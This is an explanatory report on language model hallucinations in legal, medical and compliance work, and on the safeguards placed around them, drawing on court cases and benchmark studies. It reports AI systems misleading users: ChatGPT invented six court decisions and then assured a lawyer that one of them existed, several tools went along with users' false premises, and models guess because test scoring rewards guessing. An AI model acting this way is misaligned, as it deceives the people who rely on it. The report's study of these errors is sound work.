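# Retrieval, citation checking, validators, refusal rules and human review as safeguards against language model errors in law, medicine and compliance

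## What errors do language models make in high-stakes work, and what safeguards are put around them?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text piece by piece. Lawyers use these models to draft briefs, doctors and patients ask them medical questions, and compliance staff use them to interpret the rules their organisation must follow. The models sometimes produce a statement or citation that is false or that its source does not support, which is usually called a hallucination. Organisations use five main safeguards to prevent or catch these errors: retrieval of documents for the model to work from, citation checkers, validators, refusal rules and human review.

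The best-known failure comes from a New York lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he asked ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine, for decisions supporting the claim. In the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) found that six of the decisions Schwartz relied on did not exist. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had a panel of judges, a docket number and a citation to the Federal Reporter, the series that prints federal appeal decisions. The docket number and citation belonged to two other cases. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether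 Varghese was real, the answer was that it "does indeed exist". Castel found that Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca had acted in bad faith, in large part because they stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find them. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two men and their firm.

A model can produce such a reference because legal citations have a regular form. They give party names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page, a court and a year in the same order, and a program trained to predict text learns that order well. Which number goes with which name is arbitrary and cannot be worked out from the format. If the model has not learned that link, the most probable next words may still form a correctly formatted citation.

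Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the mathematics. They compare writing valid statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and false, and prove that a model that fails at the sorting must also fail at the writing:

err ≥ 2s − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and s is the share of mistakes made when using the model's own probabilities to sort an equal mix of valid and false statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. No pattern connects a person with a date, so s is large for any birthday missing from the training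 text. If 20% of birthdays appear in that text exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that first stage.

This does not make invented citations inevitable. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear more than once in its training text, and they give references to books and articles as an example. An obscure appeal decision may not appear that often, though a landmark judgment does. A model could also avoid the error by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training has not made this routine because of how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. When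 they asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Newer models make fewer errors overall, although progress on legal citations has been uneven. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations. The share that pointed to no real case, or to a case with another name, fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a further substantial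 reduction on conversations in which users had complained of errors. These tests count factual errors of every kind, so they do not show whether the rate of false citations has fallen since GPT-5.1.

### Kinds of error, from easy to hard to detect

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors in American court filings into five types, which make up all of the table below except the last row, which comes from medicine. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, point out that a source may exist and support a claim but still be inadequate for someone about to act on the claim.

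| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | A search of a complete database |
| Name and reference belong to different sources | "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." carried the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Looking up the number and comparing names |
| The page is wrong | Page 511 in place of page 514 | A copy with the official page numbers |
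| The quotation is altered | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | The exact text of the source |
| The source does not support the claim | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation that the opinion does not contain | Reading the source with understanding |
| The source is real and supportive but outdated or unsuitable | Advice for a pregnant patient rests on a guideline that its publisher has since withdrawn (an invented example) | Knowledge of later changes and of the user's situation |

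Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup is enough to find a missing case or a mismatched name. But checking a pincite (the exact page or paragraph cited), a quotation or a holding requires the opinion itself, which may be behind a paywall.

The order is only approximate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test collection of false academic citations, ranks 14 types by how much effort a person needs to check them. A made-up article identifier is in the easy tier because it can be checked with one lookup, while a realistic but wholly invented paper is in the hard tier. Failing to find a source is weak proof that it does not exist. Schwartz explained away his failure to find the Varghese decision ("Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed."). False references can also look real. According to CIDRAP's *Review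 uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the fakes that reviewers found were on topic and correctly formatted, with plausible dates and the names of real researchers.

One document can contain several of these errors. The invented Varghese opinion cited a real Supreme Court case, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, by its correct name and number but attributed words to it that the case does not contain. It also cited *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about penalties for lawyers' misconduct, to support a point about bankruptcy.

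Two other kinds of error can occur without a faulty citation. A model can omit something important, such as an exception to a rule or the uncertainty of a medical finding, or it can accept a false assumption in the question. Schwartz assumed in his prompts that federal courts had extended the time limit because of an airline's bankruptcy, and ChatGPT supplied decisions that supported this. Researchers have fewer test questions for false assumptions. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) has 317 questions, of which only 13 contain a false premise that a good answer must correct. Another three depend on the date or the jurisdiction.

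### Five safeguards and one question

Suppose a compliance officer at a pharmacy chain in a fictional country asks a system whether a pharmacy may disclose a patient's record to an insurer. Section 14 of the country's Health Records Act lets a pharmacy give an insurer the details needed to pay a claim, but an amendment passed this year requires the patient's written consent if the record includes psychiatric medicine. The officer has not mentioned that the request came from a life insurer, which does not pay pharmacy bills.

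The first safeguard is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model as material for the answer. With section 14 in its input, the model is less likely to invent a statute. But if the collection holds last year's Act, the answer will rest on outdated law, and if the search misses the amendment, the answer will probably omit consent. Answers written from retrieved documents can also still contain hallucinations, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes of medical systems. Suppose the model drafts this answer, which cites a guidance note that does not exist: "Yes. Section 14 permits a pharmacy to disclose a patient's record to an insurer, and the regulator confirmed this in Guidance Note 31."

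A citation checker is software that tests whether a cited source exists, is correctly identified and supports what the answer attributes to it. Looking up the guidance note exposes the false citation. Comparing the draft with section 14 may also show that the draft stretches "details needed to pay a claim" to cover the whole record, although this is harder to judge. The checker starts from the citations in the draft, so it won't flag an amendment that the draft never mentions.

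The draft then reaches a validator, which checks outputs against fixed requirements such as a format, a list of permitted values or a formal rule. The pharmacy chain might require every answer about disclosure to state who receives the data, on what legal basis, and whether the patient must consent. The draft has no entry for consent, so the validator rejects it. But if the model's next draft contains "consent: not required", the validator will accept it unless somebody has added the amendment to the rules.

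A refusal rule is a condition under which the system must decline to answer or pass the question to a person. Some rules can apply before retrieval, for example to questions outside the system's field. Here, the rule might require a person to take over when the type of insurer is unknown, which would expose the officer's hidden assumption. It might also apply when a warning from the citation checker remains unresolved. Models also decline without any outside rule, at very different rates. In a test of short factual questions in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of questions and o4-mini to 1%. The drawback of refusing is that some of the withheld answers would have been right.

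Human review is the last safeguard. A privacy lawyer can ask who sent the request, and may know about the amendment. A qualified reviewer with enough time could in principle catch every error in the table, as well as omissions and false assumptions. In practice, people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias, and a review can be too shallow to find any errors. LoDuca, who signed the filing in *Mata*, had read it for style but had not looked at any of the decisions it cited. Peng and Feng argue that organisations should specify a reviewer's qualifications and what the review must cover, because a general promise of human oversight leaves both undefined.

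### How researchers measure errors and checks

Most measurements begin by splitting an answer into claims. Das and colleagues define a claim as "a minimal, self-contained factual statement". The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucinated claim. The answer-level rate is usually much higher. If 2% of claims are hallucinated and errors are independent, about 18% of ten-claim answers (1 − 0.98^10) and 33% of twenty-claim answers contain at least one hallucinated claim.

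Errors in real answers may not be independent. If 2% of claims are false and each answer makes ten claims, the share of answers with at least one false claim can be anywhere from 2%, if every claim in those answers is false, to 20%, if no answer has more than one. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* that sources failed to support about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search, and that nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. If errors were independent at that rate, 66% of answers with just three statements would contain an unsupported one, so the unsupported statements must have clustered unless most answers were very short.

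Definitions also differ between studies. An earlier version of the same research, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), counts a statement as supported if any source in the same answer backs it. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. The two figures are close partly because the second excludes answers with only minor errors.

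A check's recall is the share of real errors it catches, and its precision is the share of its warnings that point to real errors. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false and a checker issues 60 warnings, 15 of them justified, its recall is 75% (15 of 20) and its precision is 25% (15 of 60). The other 45 warnings are false alarms. Correcting every error the checker finds leaves 5 false claims and lowers the share of ten-claim answers with at least one false claim from 18% to about 5%, again assuming independence. Das and colleagues apply the same two terms to answers. Precision is then the share of an answer's claims that the reference answer supports, and recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that the system reproduced, so lower recall means more omissions.

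Precision depends heavily on how common errors are in the material. If the same checker reviews 1,000 claims, 500 of them false, and its detection and false alarm rates stay the same, it issues 375 justified warnings and about 23 unjustified ones. Its precision is now 94%. Test sets often contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of the 1,000 excerpts they took from real briefs, and acknowledge that this proportion does not match the error rate in model-generated documents.

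## Does retrieval reduce errors in legal research?

Retrieval reduces errors in legal research, but many remain. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that three commercial research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test questions, and that GPT-4 without retrieval did so more often. The remaining errors are also harder to notice because the cited case usually exists. However, it may have decided the opposite of what it is cited for, come from a court whose rulings are not binding, or no longer be good law.

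### From documents to an answer

A model without retrieval relies on its training data, which ends at a certain date. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* cites the example of OpenAI's o3, which applied the *Chevron* doctrine in an administrative law exam. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A system that searches an up-to-date collection can avoid this error if every step of the search works.

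Before anyone asks a question, software first splits the documents into passages, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Das and colleagues used passages of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for ClaimRAG-LAW, their set of 317 questions on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's French-language civil code. Neighbouring passages shared 120 tokens, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one passage would usually appear whole in the next.

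Splitting a legal text for retrieval can separate a rule from its conditions. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, gives the example of an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that refers to "religious entities and temples of any cult". On its own, the phrase names a class of organisations and has no legal effect. The article's opening clause and the items in between identify which public bodies the rule binds and what it forbids them to do.

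Next, the software builds an index, either of words or of meanings. BM25, the standard keyword method, gives each passage D a score for a question Q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k + 1) / (f(q, D) + k × (1 − b + b × |D| / avg))

The sum runs over the words q in the question. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in passage D, and IDF(q) is larger for words that are rare in the collection, so "usufruct" counts for more than "property". |D| is the length of the passage, and avg is the average passage length. The constant k limits how much repeating a word adds to the score, and b reduces the advantage of long passages.

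Search by meaning uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into embeddings, which are vectors, or long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A search about firing an employee can therefore return a passage about dismissal even though the two share no keywords.

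Retrieval can also match a question to texts that only look related. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials. The tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order by another judge. The researchers think the embeddings of the question and the order were close because the plaintiff's name was Luther and the short order contains the word "judge" nine times.

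The system then ranks the passages by score and keeps the top few. Das and colleagues kept ten, so a passage in eleventh place never reached the model. The right passage may rank low if the question does not name the legal issue. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit against an airline over a fatal crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI, a tool from Thomson Reuters, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

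Finally, the software places the selected passages in the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. A model can misread even the right passage. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court described the defendant's announcement that it would recognise players' rights to content they made in the game Second Life. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters tool, reported that the court itself had recognised those rights.

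The way a tool adds citations can also hide errors. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool adds them after writing the text and leaves out cases that carry a red flag, Westlaw's own marker for bad law. One answer stated an exception to a rule without any citation, in wording that matched a Missouri decision the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. Leaving out the citation kept the false statement in the answer and made it harder to check.

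### The 2024 test of commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues tested the three tools and GPT-4 on 202 questions between March and May 2024. They copied 20 from LegalBench, an existing set of legal test questions, and 20 from bar exam practice material, and wrote or adapted the other 162. Of the 202, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

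Legal experts graded each answer by hand. An answer was correct if it was accurate and relevant, even if it covered only part of the question. It was grounded if its key statements cited sources that supported them and applied to the case. An answer was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or backed a statement with a source that did not support it or did not apply. An answer was incomplete if it did not address the question, or if it was correct but lacked citations for its key statements. Another grader marked 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

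| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers: | | | |
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
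| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The percentages can add up to more than 100% because one answer may have several causes of error. Based on these causes, better search would probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often found relevant sources and then drew the wrong conclusion from them. The graders had to infer the causes because the tools show which documents they retrieved but not which excerpts the model received.

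GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX. All three retrieval tools had lower rates, partly because they answered less often. Excluding incomplete answers, the rates were about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The prompt also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it decline less often.

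Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI's answers had averaged 350 words with the same error rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). By this rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two tools.

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test the vendors' advertised promises to avoid or eliminate hallucinations, so none of these figures is the error rate of ordinary legal work.

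The first version of the study, published on 23 May 2024, led to a dispute because it covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI searches guidance written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not the cases and statutes that many of the questions called for. Magesh and colleagues replied that Thomson Reuters marketed this guidance for general research and had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the study came out. Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI on Trial* (2024), added the Westlaw results a week later, and they were about twice as bad as those for Ask Practical Law AI.

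LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the tests. The company described its promise as "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". A citation can meet that standard by linking to a real document, even if the document doesn't support the answer. Magesh and colleagues objected that a tool could then cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still count as hallucination-free.

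### What changed by 2025

General chatbots now do their own retrieval, so comparing a legal product with a chatbot no longer compares retrieval with no retrieval. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested the legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage in July 2025, along with ChatGPT, which searched the web by default. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had produced them. The legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the four products scored 74% to 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

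The legal products did score higher than ChatGPT on source quality, by six points on average. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that needed the most recent information. This suggests that a specialised collection still helps a lawyer who must cite authority, even if it no longer makes the answer more accurate.

Graders could give partial credit, so the accuracy scores are not the share of responses without errors and cannot be compared with the 2024 hallucination rates. LLRX's inference from the scores that about one in five responses contained errors is therefore invalid. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were all absent, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its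 results published. If vendors are more likely to withdraw after a poor result, the published scores overstate how well the industry's products perform. They also do not show whether Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool has improved since 2024.

### A randomised trial with law students

The tests so far graded a tool's output, but lawyers edit that output before using it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in the finished work. The trial, held in late 2024, gave 127 law students six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a legal memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with vLex's retrieval-based tool, Vincent AI, and two with OpenAI's o1-preview (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it had no legal database. The researchers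 randomly assigned which tool each student used for each task.

The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, 4 in the work done without AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. The difference between Vincent AI and no AI is a single error, though vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertised it as fewer hallucinations "than humans". The gap between the two tools is more convincing but still uncertain. If each of their 14 hallucinations had been equally likely with either tool, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time.

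Retrieval may not be the only reason for that gap, because Vincent AI also supplies ready-made prompts and the two products have different underlying systems. In the trial, students using a retrieval-based tool did not hand in noticeably more false material than they did unaided. They may have caught some of the tool's errors, so the trial does not measure how many it made.

Fewer hallucinations did not mean better work overall. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that o1-preview raised quality by roughly 10% to 28% on four of the six tasks, and Vincent AI by 8% to 15%. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. The evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. The only clear gain came from o1-preview, on a task where students analysed a single document they already had. Schwarcz and colleagues expected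 larger benefits from combining reasoning with retrieval, because reasoning helps with analysis and retrieval helps with sources.

### Errors per claim and per answer

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems on ClaimRAG-LAW, each pairing one of two search methods (BM25 or the embedding model E5) with one of four language models (GPT-4, GPT-5 and the smaller open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B). Newer models have since replaced all four. Software split each answer into claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported it.

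| System | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | Civil code: claims | Civil code: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 17.9% | 45.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.4% | 41.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 4.1% | 15.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
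| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 with BM25 retrieval hallucinated only 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR, yet 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. The average answer contained 17.9 claims. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers that long would contain at least one, close to the actual figure. Half of the 30 affected answers had exactly one hallucinated claim, so a lawyer who checks a few claims in such an answer will probably miss the hallucinated one. Answers with many errors were rare, but GPT-5 with E5 retrieval produced one with eight hallucinated claims and another with nine.

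Das and colleagues also measured how much of each reference answer the retrieved passages contained. For the GDPR, it was 82% to 86% with BM25 and about 66% with E5, perhaps because legal texts repeat fixed terms that a keyword search like BM25 can match exactly. In seven of the eight combinations of model and legal text, the search method that found more of the needed law led to a lower rate of hallucinated claims. The exception was GPT-4 on the civil code. This is good evidence that better retrieval reduces errors, since each comparison keeps the model the same.

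In the civil code results, BM25 found about 91% of the needed law when paired with the GPT models but only 65% when paired with Llama and Mixtral. The search runs before the model reads anything, so the choice of model should not affect what it finds. The runs apparently differed in some other way. Poor search results may therefore explain some of the two open models' very high error rates.

Better passages can also lead to longer answers, which hides the benefit. On the GDPR, GPT-4 hallucinated nearly the same share of its claims with either search method. But it wrote 13.5 claims per answer with BM25 and 6.9 with E5, so more of its BM25 answers contained an error.

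The definition of a hallucinated claim excludes claims that have support in the retrieved passages but may still be wrong. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, the reference answers supported 49.6% of claims. Another 48.9% had support in the retrieved passages but not in the reference answers. Das and colleagues treat these as incorrect and conclude that models misread relevant passages more often than they invent claims. But a long answer can contain true details that a short reference answer omits, and the 48.9% figure does not separate these from misreadings.

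They also tried to distinguish claims that merely lack support from claims that the evidence contradicts, which are a more serious error in law, but the resulting numbers are not reliable. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, the rates were 5.6% for all hallucinated claims and 1.5% for contradicted ones, which would mean that most hallucinated claims only lacked support. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, however, 8.3% of answers contained a hallucinated claim and 16.6% contained a contradicted one, which is impossible if contradicted claims are a subset of hallucinated ones. When an expert checked the labelling software on GDPR claims, the software had found one of seven real contradictions, and only 2.6% of its contradiction labels were right.

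The ranking of the systems changed when a legal expert wrote new questions. GPT-4 had generated the original questions, and an expert had checked them. On 71 new questions about the civil code, the answer-level rate of GPT-5 with BM25 rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, compared with 9.9% for GPT-4 with BM25. On 71 new questions about the GDPR, GPT-4 with E5 did best at 4.2%. Llama still performed poorly, but an organisation that chose the best system in the first test would have had one of the weaker GPT systems in the second.

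### Questions with a false assumption

Retrieval gives little protection when the user asks about a rule that does not exist. One question in ClaimRAG-LAW is how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but no passage in it rules one out. The search returns the nearest passages about assessments and transparency, and the model may base its answer on them.

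The expert's new questions included 26 about the GDPR that contained false assumptions. Das and colleagues ran six systems on them, and all six hallucinated more often than on general questions. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 30.8% of its answers, compared with 15.6% on general questions, and GPT-4 with E5 did so in 11.5%, compared with zero. On questions about the civil code, four of the six systems did worse when the question contained a false assumption.

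Magesh and colleagues found the opposite. Accuracy was highest on their 22 questions with false assumptions, and agreement with the user's mistake was the rarest cause of hallucination in all three commercial tools. LLRX nevertheless cites their study when it lists such agreement among the most dangerous patterns. Scoring may explain some of the difference between the two studies, because Magesh and colleagues gave credit, on these questions only, for a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. The commercial tools may also have had instructions to question the user's assumptions.

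Legal research tools that use retrieval still made errors. In a trial run before the registered test, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, when she had in fact joined the majority. It attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright.

### What similarity search leaves out

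A search engine can find passages whose text resembles a question, but that text may not contain the facts that determine whether a passage is the law that applies. These facts include where the passage applies, when it was in force, the rank of the court, and how later court decisions or legislation affected it.

Jurisdiction is a common difficulty. Courts in two states may interpret statutes differently even when the wording is nearly the same. In the Vals AI test, scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that covered more than one jurisdiction, although there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's scores did not fall.

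Dates cause similar problems. An amended section may differ from the old one by a few words, so the two versions have almost the same embedding. De Martim points out that an amending law often states only the new wording. To find the text that applied on a past date, one has to apply each amendment to the original in order. A law may also be published months before it takes effect.

The hierarchy of courts is just as hard to infer from textual similarity. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. A state court cannot do this, and the Nebraska court had not cited the case. In another answer, the tool presented a three-judge panel's ruling as that of the full appeals court, which had overruled the panel.

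Overruled cases may be the most dangerous, because a search for an old rule can easily find the decision that abolished it, which usually discusses the rule at length. Lexis+ AI described a rule on car searches from *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A citation checker that only checks whether a case exists would accept the *Lopez* citation.

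De Martim concludes from such problems that better similarity scores cannot make legal retrieval reliable. A rule is in force on a given date only if an official act had brought it into force by then and no later act had ended or suspended it. Software should therefore keep explicit records of each law's structure, its dates and the acts that changed it, and apply fixed rules to those records. A language model could still interpret the question and write the answer.

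A similarity score depends only on the text of the question and the text of the passage. If a legislature has repealed one of two identically worded passages, both still receive the same score for every question, and improving the embedding cannot change this.

A system that uses similarity search can still remove passages from the wrong state or period before it ranks the rest, or include the court and date with each passage it gives the model. But filters can remove valid law. A red flag on Westlaw means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, so removing the case also removes any points that are still valid. Filters also miss valid cases that describe overruled ones. Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* when it presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, but it described the test from *Planned Parenthood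 v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

De Martim also argues that the main problem has moved from the language model to the search. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Wrong reasoning contributed to 61% of the hallucinated answers from Westlaw's tool, about three times the share for poor search. Ask Practical Law AI also gave the undue burden test as current law, even though the three articles it cited all discussed the end of *Roe* and *Casey*. The model already had the information that a perfect record of legal changes would have supplied.

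A more capable model might have used those articles correctly, but no model can take account of a repeal that appears in neither its training data nor the search results. De Martim reports no experiment measuring how much explicit legal records would help, and ClaimRAG-LAW has too few questions about dates or jurisdictions to settle the question. A direct test would give one model the same questions about amended and overruled law, with and without such records.

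## Does retrieval reduce errors in medical answers?

Retrieval has not reliably reduced errors in medical answers. It raises the accuracy of some weaker models on exam questions and published cases, but it has lowered the accuracy of stronger ones. The most detailed evidence comes from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), in which Kim, Sohn and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers contained errors more often with retrieved passages than without them. Retrieval makes cited sources more likely to exist, but an answer with real sources can still be wrong or unsafe.

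### Where evidence gets lost

Kim and colleagues put 200 questions to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Half were patients' questions from an online consultation platform, and the other half were case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. The researchers surveyed 35 earlier studies and built a typical retrieval pipeline, similar to those in legal research. MedCPT, a search engine that matches medical texts by meaning, returned the top 16 passages from a collection of journal articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia.

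The unit of evaluation was the must-have statement, a single fact that an adequate answer has to include, such as a condition that makes a drug dangerous. Doctors had already marked these statements in the reference answers to the patients' questions. For the exam cases, GPT-4o picked them out of expert explanations, and a medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with 80.9% of its choices. The 200 questions had 1,924 must-have statements.

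Eighteen experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students compared passages and citations with the must-have statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

The search missed much of the needed evidence. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages at least partly supported a must-have statement, and for 31% of questions none did. The 16 passages covered 53.6% of the must-have statements for patients' questions but only 27.8% for exam cases. An exam case lists symptoms and test results, while the passage needed to answer it may discuss a disease that the case never names. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

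Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models then cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for Llama). GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited about a quarter.

Both models also cited sources that the search had not returned, which made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers checked a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. If the sample was typical, about 1.5% of all GPT-4o references and 27% of all Llama references were unverifiable. Giving a model real documents therefore does not stop it from inventing others, unless the software restricts citations to the search results.

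Retrieval did not improve the final answers. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of answers that fully covered every must-have statement fell by 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 2.0 points for Llama.

GPT-4o's decline was 12 fewer error-free answers out of 200, or 6 percentage points, and Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. The margin of error would be about 9 points either way if the two sets of answers were independent samples, but it should be smaller because both sets answer the same questions. The experts also agreed only moderately about which statements were factual (0.512, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test provides no evidence that this pipeline reduced errors, but how much harm it did is uncertain.

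### How missing evidence causes omissions

A model given retrieved passages tends to write about their contents and may leave out facts it would otherwise have mentioned. Kim and colleagues measured this by comparing how fully each model covered the same must-have statements with and without retrieval.

| Was the supporting passage found and cited? | GPT-4o: without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: without → with retrieval |
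|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The last row is the best evidence that poor search causes omissions. The search ran before the model wrote its answer, so the answer could not affect which facts fell into that row. The gains in the top row are harder to interpret, because a model that mentions a fact will probably also cite the passage containing it. The row may just contain the facts that the model mentioned.

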